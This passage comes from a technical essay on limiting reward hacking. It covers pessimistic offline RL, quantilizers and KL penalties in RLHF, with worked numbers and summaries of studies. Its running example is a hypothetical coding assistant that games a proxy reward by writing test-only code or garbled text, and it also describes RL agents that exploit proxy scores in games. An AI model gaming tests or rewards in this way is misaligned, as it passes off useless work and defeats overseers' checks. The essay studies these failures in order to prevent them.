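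The coding assistant's log provides almost no protection of this kind. All four responses have some probability under the base policy, so the constraint allows all of them. The garbled text scores highest under the proxy reward, so ε is 0.9, the largest loss possible. If the designers deleted the garbled text and the test-only code from the log, the careful fix would score highest and the loss would be zero. After that deletion, even a reward chosen to do harm could cause a loss of at most 0.3, the gap between the careful fix and the ordinary one.

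Li and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as doubly robust, because it can learn a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. In both cases, the data must cover an optimal policy. In reward hacking the reward is wrong, so only the second condition can apply. Positive bias is defined in terms of the true reward, so nobody can confirm it without some knowledge of that reward.

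### Scores on simulated robots

The main experiments tested five algorithms on 15 logs from the D4RL collection and 15 from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Two of the five, ATAC and PSPI, have been proved sufficiently pessimistic. The others were conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return and does not explicitly maximize reward.

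The table gives a selection of ATAC's scores on the D4RL scale, where an expert gets about 100.

| Robot and log | Average in log | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, one mediocre policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
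| Walker, many policies | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper and the walker can fall, which ends the episode, so their logs from a single mediocre policy have a strong length bias. On these logs, agents trained with wrong rewards did better than both the log's average and agents trained by imitation. Episodes in the hopper's mediocre log lasted 457 steps on average, while agents trained on it with any of the three wrong rewards stayed up for more than 997 steps.

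The logs from many policies contain more ways to stay upright, some of them slow or clumsy. Wrong rewards hurt performance much more with these logs, although the agents still did far better than the average in the log.

The half-cheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, so its logs have no length bias. Wrong rewards did little harm when all the data came from an expert. On the mixture of mediocre and expert data, the negated reward brought ATAC down to 41.0, PSPI to 42.2 and conservative Q-learning to 42.4, close to the average of 40.7 in the mediocre policy's own log. The true reward is mostly forward speed, so the negated one rewards running backward. Pessimism seems to have kept the agents from doing that, but it didn't prevent them from copying the slower, mediocre policy.

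The negated reward is the closest the experiments come to reward hacking with familiar behaviour, because it consistently favours bad behaviour, as an exploitable proxy does. A reward of zero gives the agent no reason to prefer one well-covered policy to another, and random rewards give it little. ATAC's lowest score came from the negated reward in four of the six rows.

On the robot-arm tasks, the bias came from how Li and colleagues recorded the episodes. They ended each successful episode at the goal and marked the goal as a state where the arm could stay forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for ATAC with the true reward and between 83 and 92 percent for ATAC with the wrong ones. In the original version of these tasks, every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note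 that such data have no positive bias in general.

### How much the true reward helped

These experiments used the true reward in two ways. First, Li and colleagues used it to tune the strength of pessimism. For each log and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. On the hopper's mediocre log, they chose a value of 100 for ATAC's main setting with zero rewards and 1 with negated rewards.

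The final tests used new random seeds, which exposed at least one setting that had been chosen because of a lucky tuning score (the winner's curse). On one hopper log with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning but only 58.8 in the final test.

The second way was to remove falls from the data, which required someone to know that falling was bad. For the hopper and the walker, the researchers deleted the moment of falling from the logs whenever they used a wrong reward. If they had left it in, lying on the ground would have counted as a state within the data, and an agent could have "survived" by falling over.

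The deletion also partly explains the most surprising result, that agents trained with wrong rewards sometimes score higher than agents trained with the true one. On a log of random hopper behaviour, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with every reward set to zero. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it scored 18.8.

Deleting the falls from the walker logs makes conservative Q-learning's results hard to interpret. On the mediocre log, its score with the true reward fell from 81.4 to 2.1 once the falls were deleted, so its score of 2.0 with zero rewards may not show sensitivity to the reward. The authors suspect that training became unstable without the signals that mark the end of an episode. The half-cheetah logs avoid this problem because they have no falls. On the mediocre half-cheetah log, conservative Q-learning scored 57.2 with the true reward and about 43 with each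 wrong reward, close to imitation's 42.2.

On most logs, the decision transformer's scores hardly changed when the reward was changed. On the walker's mediocre log, they stayed between 75.5 and 76.6. This is weak evidence about pessimism, because the decision transformer does not explicitly maximize reward.

### Independent evidence and later use

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had separately found that agents trained on many D4RL logs do well even when every reward is replaced with zero or with the log's average reward. On the mediocre half-cheetah log, advantage-weighted regression scored 4,096 with the true reward and 3,898 with zero rewards. They argued that many offline algorithms resemble imitation, which is enough when the data come from an expert. They also showed that advantage-weighted regression becomes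 exact imitation when all rewards are zero. Imitation cannot explain the results of Li and colleagues' hopper agents, which did much better than imitation would.

Shin and colleagues also found cases where the reward mattered a great deal. In a medium-sized maze, where the logged agent travelled between random goals, the score fell from 134.6 with the true reward to 34.5 with all rewards set to zero. Such a log contains many examples of how to keep moving but little information about which destination the designers want.

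The effect is a nuisance for researchers who learn rewards from human preferences, because a benchmark cannot measure the quality of a learned reward if the agent barely uses it. They now screen their test data for it. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests the same three wrong rewards on its own datasets and treats a dataset as unsuitable if agents do well with them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a zero-reward baseline for each task for much the same reason.

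### Diverse data and harmful data

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well. A diverse dataset therefore helps when the reward is correct, but when the reward is wrong, it also gives the algorithm more bad policies to choose from. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can hurt performance when good rewards are unavailable, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible.

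Li and colleagues tested whether removing bad behaviour from the log before training would make an agent safer. On 16 safety datasets, they deleted every step that carried a safety cost, then ran ATAC unchanged with the ordinary task reward. It stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, while the best specialized safety method for each dataset did so on seven. On tasks that involve moving in a circle, its costs were about three to six times the limit. On the project's website, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, they suggest this approach for settings where collecting unsafe data would be expensive or unethical.

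Filtering needs a way to recognize bad behaviour, and designers who could recognize every exploit could also score it correctly. But a filter can be cruder than a reward, because it can throw out every doubtful example without ranking the rest.

The survival instinct can also make the agent behave in ways the designers don't want. Suppose the grid world's recordings stopped whenever the agent reached the key, without marking the key as a place to stay, but ran to the end when the agent touched lava. With the true reward and no count penalty, the algorithm's floor at the point where the recordings stopped would be −12, so the route to the key would be worth about −11. A route that touched the lava once and was recorded to the end would be worth −1.19. The agent would choose the lava even though every reward was correct. The usual guarantee would not apply, because the recordings would not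 cover what a good policy does after reaching the key.

Li and colleagues warn that if the logged data reflects racial or gender bias, a pessimistic agent may reproduce it, and relabelling the data with a better reward may not easily fix this.

### Language models

The theorem gives little direct support for relying on the same effect in language models. Their training text includes deception, careless code and other things designers don't want, and nobody cut those passages short where they went wrong. The strict constraint also rules out no answers for a standard language model, because its base distribution gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. And when the action is one whole answer, there are no later states in which the agent could run out of data. Length bias might matter more for a system that acts over many steps, if its developers recorded good runs in full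 and stopped bad ones early.

Language models also sometimes improve under wrong rewards, but neither of the two explanations below involves avoiding states that the data don't cover. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose scores on standard mathematics tests rose after training on rewards that were random, based only on format, or incorrect. It hypothesizes that this training makes the models retrieve answers they had already memorized. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect of random rewards to entropy, or how widely a model spreads its choices. With the usual clipping, which limits the size of each update, training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy and extracts little information from the rewards.

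*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It trained two versions of the OLMo-2 model on the same stored answers and the same random rewards. The two versions had different outcomes across 16 paired runs, so the difference must come from what each had learned before. As with the robots, much depends on what the system starts with. But random rewards don't favour any particular exploit, whereas a proxy that gives full marks to code written only to pass the tests rewards that exploit every time.

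*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studied models that learn within a prompt by reading earlier attempts at a task along with their rewards. Swapping the high and low rewards reduced the benefit only slightly, and the models still did much better than random sampling on all three benchmarks. Random rewards, or no rewards at all, worked about as well as true ones. The paper concludes that the models mostly imitate the attempts they see. If so, a model shown several examples of test-only code might copy them even when each is correctly given a reward of zero.

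## Quantilizers and the cap on how far any action is amplified

A base distribution that rules out no actions, such as a language model's, can still limit how often an agent takes each one. A quantilizer favours high-scoring actions but makes no action more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system designed to cure cancer, which might lower cancer rates by making people more likely to die of something else. If the base distribution reflects what people would do, this plan already has a tiny probability, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most a fixed factor.

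### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution D, a proxy reward U and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions from highest proxy reward to lowest and works down the list until the base probabilities of the actions it has included add up to q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. An action above the cutoff has probability D(a)/q, the action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and actions below it get none. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under D.

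For the coding assistant, the choice of q has these effects.

| q | Ordinary fix | Careful fix | Test-only code | Garbled text | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5.0% | 0.01% | 0.67 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10.0% | 0.02% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 83% | 16.6% | 0.03% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 1.02 | 0 |

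The true reward peaks at 0.75 when q is 0.3, well above the 0.669 that best-of-N reached. At that point the quantilizer has dropped every ordinary fix, and careful fixes still outnumber test-only code by five to one, as they did in the base distribution. Lowering q further removes careful fixes. Below about 0.18 the assistant does worse than its base policy, and at 0.05 it has no honest fixes left. Garbled text stays rare until q is much lower, because it was so rare in the base distribution.

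The proxy reward rises down the whole table, so designers who tuned q by the proxy would pass the peak without noticing. Demski and Garrabrant warn about parameters like this, where further adjustment improves performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its true reward, or zero if it doesn't. Since a quantilizer Q never gives an action more than D(a)/q,

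$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

The inequality holds for any cost function that is never negative, so the designers don't have to know which actions are harmful. It can fail if some costs are negative, because raising the weight on a negative cost makes the sum smaller. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a hundred times.

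Subtracting this cost from the proxy reward gives a floor for the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{true reward}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

The coding assistant's base policy has an average hidden cost of 0.0499 × 1.0 + 0.0001 × 3.0 = 0.0502. The floor is 0.62 at q = 1, 0.64 at q = 0.5, 0.67 at q = 0.3 and 0.40 at q = 0.1. Designers who chose q for the highest floor would pick 0.3, which also gives the highest true reward.

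But to make that choice, they need a good estimate of the average hidden cost. If they estimate it at 0.005, a tenth of the correct figure, the floor would appear highest at q = 0.05, where the assistant produces only exploits. If they estimate it at 0.1, they would choose q = 1 and gain nothing over the base policy.

### Why no other rule has a better worst case

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal when the designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base distribution.

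Suppose a rule makes an action t times as likely as it is under D. In the worst case, all of the hidden cost falls on that action. If the average cost under D is k, the average cost under the rule is then tk. The largest factor by which a rule multiplies any action's probability therefore determines the rule's worst-case average cost.

To earn the most proxy reward without multiplying any action's probability by more than t, a rule should raise the highest-scoring action to t times its base probability, then do the same for the next-highest, and continue until the probabilities add up to one. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

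The actual reward can be far higher than the guaranteed one. An assistant that always wrote the careful fix would earn 0.9. But this makes the careful fix four times as likely, so designers who knew only the average hidden cost would have to allow for all of it falling on careful fixes. Each careful fix would then have a hidden cost of 0.0502/0.25 = 0.20, for a guaranteed reward of 0.60. A 0.25-quantilizer has the same cap and a better guarantee, 0.64, but it actually earns 0.72. Designers who suspected that the very highest scores were the least trustworthy could discard the top 5 percent of responses and sample from the next 25 percent, which are all careful fixes. This choice does not follow from the theorem, which assumes that designers have no such suspicion.

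A rule that takes actions with zero base probability has no guarantee, since the average cost under D places no limit on the cost of those actions. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this is a problem for many methods that mix imitation with optimization. When a robot can choose any torque in a continuous range, each exact torque has probability zero. An agent that picks the single torque with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations could therefore suffer an unlimited loss. The quantilizer's cap, by contrast, keeps its KL divergence from D at or below ln(1/q), although a small KL divergence does not imply a cap.

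### When the proxy can also be too low

In practice, a proxy can also understate how good an action is. Carey writes the true reward as the proxy reward U plus a hidden reward I, which may be positive or negative, and assumes only that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The reasoning is that teachers may leave something out of the stated reward but will then show it in their behaviour. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how positive or negative the hidden reward can be.

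| Possible hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most c | Quantilization | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Optimization or imitation | The larger of max U − c and E_D[U] − k |
| No limit either way | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

Carey's k is a net figure, in which hidden benefits offset hidden harms. A large harm in the demonstrations can therefore leave k unchanged if an equally large benefit offsets it. A quantilizer may then keep the harm and drop the benefit.

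If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, they can cancel out under the base policy and still undo any strategy except imitation. At q = 0.5, the coding assistant writes careful fixes 50 percent of the time instead of 25, and ordinary fixes 40 percent instead of 70. Suppose each careful fix does a hidden harm of 4L and each ordinary fix brings a hidden benefit of 1.43L. These average out to zero under the base policy. Under the quantilizer, the harm averages 2L and the benefit only 0.57L, for a net loss of 1.43L. Because L can be arbitrarily large, the quantilizer's true reward has no lower bound.

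If the hidden reward is never below −c, maximizing the proxy guarantees at least the highest proxy score minus c. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than both maximizing the proxy and imitation do. For the coding assistant, the highest proxy score is 3.0 and the worst hidden reward is −3.0, on garbled text, so maximizing the proxy guarantees 3.0 − 3.0 = 0, while imitation guarantees 0.645.

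Which case applies is a judgement about the task. Quantilization suits a narrow job whose stated reward covers the benefits but omits things the system might break. It is less suited to an agent with far-reaching influence. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Even a small everyday choice can have large consequences for someone later. The good and bad consequences may roughly cancel over all ordinary behaviour, but they need not cancel within the top tenth.

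### Three games with a misleading score

Carey tested quantilizers on three modified games, training the agents on a proxy reward and also measuring a true reward. In the first, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewards it at each moment for how far right it is. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop far and stay upright, and the proxy is how far it leans forward, which correlated with good performance in the human demonstrations. The third is a pinball game whose proxy is the ordinary score. The true reward subtracts a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, where it can score points indefinitely.

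Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. The fraction kept ranged from one half to one hundredth. There were 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball.

In all three games, standard reinforcement learning earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in each game.

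Imitating all the demonstrations was a harder baseline to beat. On the hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger values of q did not. On the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but this is true only of the optimizer baselines.

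These results don't follow the theory closely. The clearest success came on the hopper, but the quantilizer has a guarantee only in pinball, the one game of the three in which the hidden reward is never positive. Carey suggests that practice may fall short of the theorems because the agents saw only a sample from the base distribution and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer. The amount of data may have mattered too, since one percent of the demonstrations is 38 examples for the hopper but about four for pinball. With five training runs per setting, the experiments are better evidence that quantilizers avoid crude exploits than that they improve on their demonstrators.

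### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. Their example is a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

No agent can handle this problem without further assumptions. Every possible task has a counterpart with the same observed rewards, but with each true reward r replaced by 1 − r. The agent can't tell the two apart, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In the example, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reward for baking cakes is corrupted.

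Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the S states have corrupt rewards and that good states are plentiful, in the sense that at most a share δ of the states has a true reward below δ. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and remains in it. At least (1 − δ)S states pass this threshold and at most m of them are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least

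$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)\,S}\right).$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/S), which guarantees at least (1 − √(m/S))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt (m/S = 0.001), the agent loses at most about 0.06 out of a possible 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly everything.

Randomness helps here because a maximizer tends to seek out corrupt states, but how much it helps depends on what the agent randomizes over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt one. Common methods of randomizing over actions nearly always lead to the corrupt state, whereas an agent that picks between the two states with equal probability avoids it half the time.

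Everitt and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They averaged the true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Q-learning with randomized actions | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
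| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An agent choosing uniformly among the high-scoring tiles would earn an average of 0.60 with two goals and 0.72 with four, close to the measured averages. With one goal it would earn 0.45, but the quantilizers earned less, especially at δ = 0.8, the threshold the formula gives for this grid. The formula relies on good states being plentiful, but nearly every tile here gives a reward of 0.1. Results also varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it.

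In most tasks an agent can't earn reward by standing still, so it has to choose among whole policies. Sampling evenly from the high-scoring policies can fail badly, because thousands of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' more general agent groups policies by the states that supply their reward, and gives more weight to policies that get reward from many states. They say it would need too much data and computation for practical use.

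### How the factor grows over repeated choices

The cap applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of T choices separately, a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1 and three choices, the factor can reach 1,000.

Suppose the coding assistant fixes three bugs in a payment system, and money goes missing only if all three fixes are test-only code. If the base policy chooses each fix independently, money goes missing in about one in 8,000 attempts. Using a separate 0.1-quantilizer for each fix raises that to about one in eight.

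Harms that simply add up do not compound in this way. If each piece of test-only code does the same amount of harm regardless of the others, the expected total rises from 0.15 pieces to 1.5, still a factor of ten. Quantilizing each choice separately is therefore reasonable when the designers are confident that the harm comes from individual actions, but dangerous when harmless-looking steps can combine into something worse.

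Language models produce an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Quantilizing each token with q = 0.5 would allow a 200-token answer to be amplified by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60, which is effectively no limit. Quantilizing the complete answer with the same q caps the factor at 2.

Treating a long plan as one choice restores the guarantee but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps whose proxy scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing from the top tenth at every step raises the total score by about 175 standard deviations of a single step's score. Choosing from the top tenth of complete plans raises it by only about 17.5, because high and low scores largely offset each other within each plan.

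### Finding and using a base distribution

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution, so a quantilizer built on unsafe behaviour is unsafe too. If the base distribution is an imitation of trusted people, a quantilizer can amplify the imitation's mistakes along with its good actions. The harmful action in Cohen and colleagues' example has a probability of 0.005, so if it scores highly, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it half the time.

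Defenders can reply that the base distribution D doesn't have to be perfect. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion under D, a 0.01-quantilizer raises that probability to at most one in ten million, whatever the proxy rewards. The designers need evidence that catastrophes are very rare under D, and they may be able to get it when D is human behaviour in a familiar job. The reply fails for exploits that are already common under D, such as the test-only code.

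The same idea answers a standard objection to agents that aim for a merely good result. The objection is that building a powerful maximizer is a very effective way to get that result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. That seems right for a distribution based on human office work, but less certain for one based on human programmers, who routinely write optimizing software.

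Quantilizers are also difficult to build. The *Quantilization* reference page on the online forum LessWrong describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a writer who proposes a different kind of cautious AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

A developer can approximate a quantilizer without any training by drawing 1,000 answers from a base language model, scoring them all and returning a random one from the top 100. Each decision requires many more than 1/q answers, so the method is practical at q = 0.1 but infeasible at one in a million. Training a network on the selected answers, as Carey did, avoids the repeated sampling but loses the exact guarantee.

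### How much optimization a quantilizer allows

Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than a maximizer with a short output. A maximizer limited to n bits can send 2^n possible messages, so with a suitable list of random strategies it could pick one that scores about as well as a strategy from the top 2^−n of the distribution. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of roughly 2^−n, and a quantilizer with q near that value would score at least as well. So, up to a constant number of bits, a q-quantilizer performs like a maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 20 bits at q = one in a million. A critic who doubts that limiting an AI system's output would make it safe can conclude that quantilizers add nothing.

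The equivalence is about how high a score each agent can reach, and agents with the same score may differ greatly in safety. A maximizer choosing from a fixed list always takes the top entry, even if it is disastrous, while a quantilizer spreads its choices over everything above the cutoff.

The comparison is fairer when the bits select from fresh samples of a trusted distribution. Choosing one of ten human-like answers takes 3.3 bits. Under any selection rule, an answer can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so selection makes it at most ten times as likely as before. Best-of-N therefore amplifies any answer by at most a factor of N. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap and earns at least as much proxy reward. But at a cap of ten, the coding assistant earns a true reward of 0.53 with best-of-N and 0.45 with the quantilizer.

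The remaining objection is that quantilizers lose performance, and Shah and colleagues do not expect them to be worth that loss. The size of the loss depends on the task. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top tenth of actions averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth 2.67 and the top thousandth 3.37. Each tenfold rise in the possible hidden harm brings a smaller improvement in score, so a moderate q gives up little. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets. Circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning the race, so a quantilizer could accept the lower score and choose among many winning strategies.

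The loss is much greater when good solutions are extremely rare. If the base distribution produces a correct proof of a hard theorem once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer produces one at most once in ten million. The same cap applies to a correct proof and an equally rare exploit.

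## The KL penalty in training from human feedback

A quantilizer puts a fixed cap on how much more likely any action can become. Developers who train language models from human feedback usually choose a softer constraint, a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy. An answer can then become thousands of times as likely as it was under the base policy if its proxy reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

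### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Training usually has three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate human demonstrations, which gives them the base policy π₀. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula,

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

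in which only the difference between two scores matters. If the coding assistant's proxy rewards are on this scale, the reward model predicts that people would choose the careful fix over the ordinary one 55 percent of the time. It also predicts that they would choose garbled text over the careful fix 90 percent of the time.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize

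$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

By convention, β is the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much of the research on this stage as a study of how best to use a "KL budget", the total distance the policy may move from its starting point.

In practice, the training program computes the penalty one token at a time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the answer, while each token carries its own penalty of β times the difference between its log-probability under the new policy and under the base policy. These penalties add up to the penalty for the whole answer. Quantilizing each token is not equivalent to quantilizing the whole answer, because the caps on the tokens multiply.

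### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r in the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

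The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

For the coding assistant, the strength of the penalty has these effects.

| β | Ordinary fix | Careful fix | Test-only code | Garbled text | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
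| 1 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.643 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.632 |
| 0.3 | 42% | 29% | 11% | 18% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.513 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 4% | 2% | 90% | 8.02 | 2.78 | 0.057 |

At β = 0.5 the divergence is tiny, but garbled text is a hundred times as likely as under the base policy. At β = 0.2 the policy mostly produces garbled text. The change is abrupt because the reward is in an exponent. An answer that is k times rarer than another under the base policy becomes the more likely of the two once its proxy reward is higher by more than β ln k. Garbled text is 2,500 times rarer than the careful fix and scores 2.2 higher, so it becomes more likely when β falls below 2.2/ln 2,500, or about 0.28.

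As with the chi-squared penalty in conservative Q-learning, no value of β raises the true reward above the base policy's 0.645.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reward as evidence about which answers a well-behaved model would give, and training as a way to approximate the posterior, π\*. J(π) equals a constant minus β times the divergence of π from π\*, so maximizing J(π) moves the policy as close as possible to the posterior.

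In the running example, the prior odds of garbled text against the careful fix are 1 to 2,500. With β = 0.5, the reward model's scores count as evidence of 81 to 1 in favour of garbled text, which leaves it unlikely. With β = 0.2, the same scores count as evidence of about 60,000 to 1, which makes garbled text more likely than the careful fix. So β expresses how much the designers trust the reward model. It applies the same trust to every answer, whereas uncertainty penalties on the reward vary the trust from answer to answer.

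The Bayesian reading also gives the penalty a purpose unrelated to reward errors. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite loss of fluency and variety in tasks from translation to code generation. A developer might therefore want a KL penalty just to keep the model's output varied. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β.

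### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as a language model moves away from its base policy. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

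The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constant a describes the initial gain and b the later decline. According to these curves, best-of-N loses all of its gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with N up to 60,000.

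Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimization. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve results, but training on four times as many comparisons improved them substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

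"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two constants to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise in the proxy explains why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but normally distributed noise cannot make gold reward fall. The paper attributes most of the fall to errors on answers unlike the proxy's training data, which are the errors pessimism is meant to prevent.

The KL penalty, however, did little against it. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several penalty strengths, including none, and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping an unpenalized run early. At any given distance, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was apparently error. They warn that this result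 could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy, which slowed the drift even in runs with no explicit penalty.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-N only at a much higher divergence. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, increase divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

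The design also leaves out reward hacking that comes from wrong labels. The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so its labels were correct by definition. Human raters can give wrong labels, for example by approving code written only to pass the tests. Gao and colleagues mention this kind of error but did not measure it.

### What later studies changed

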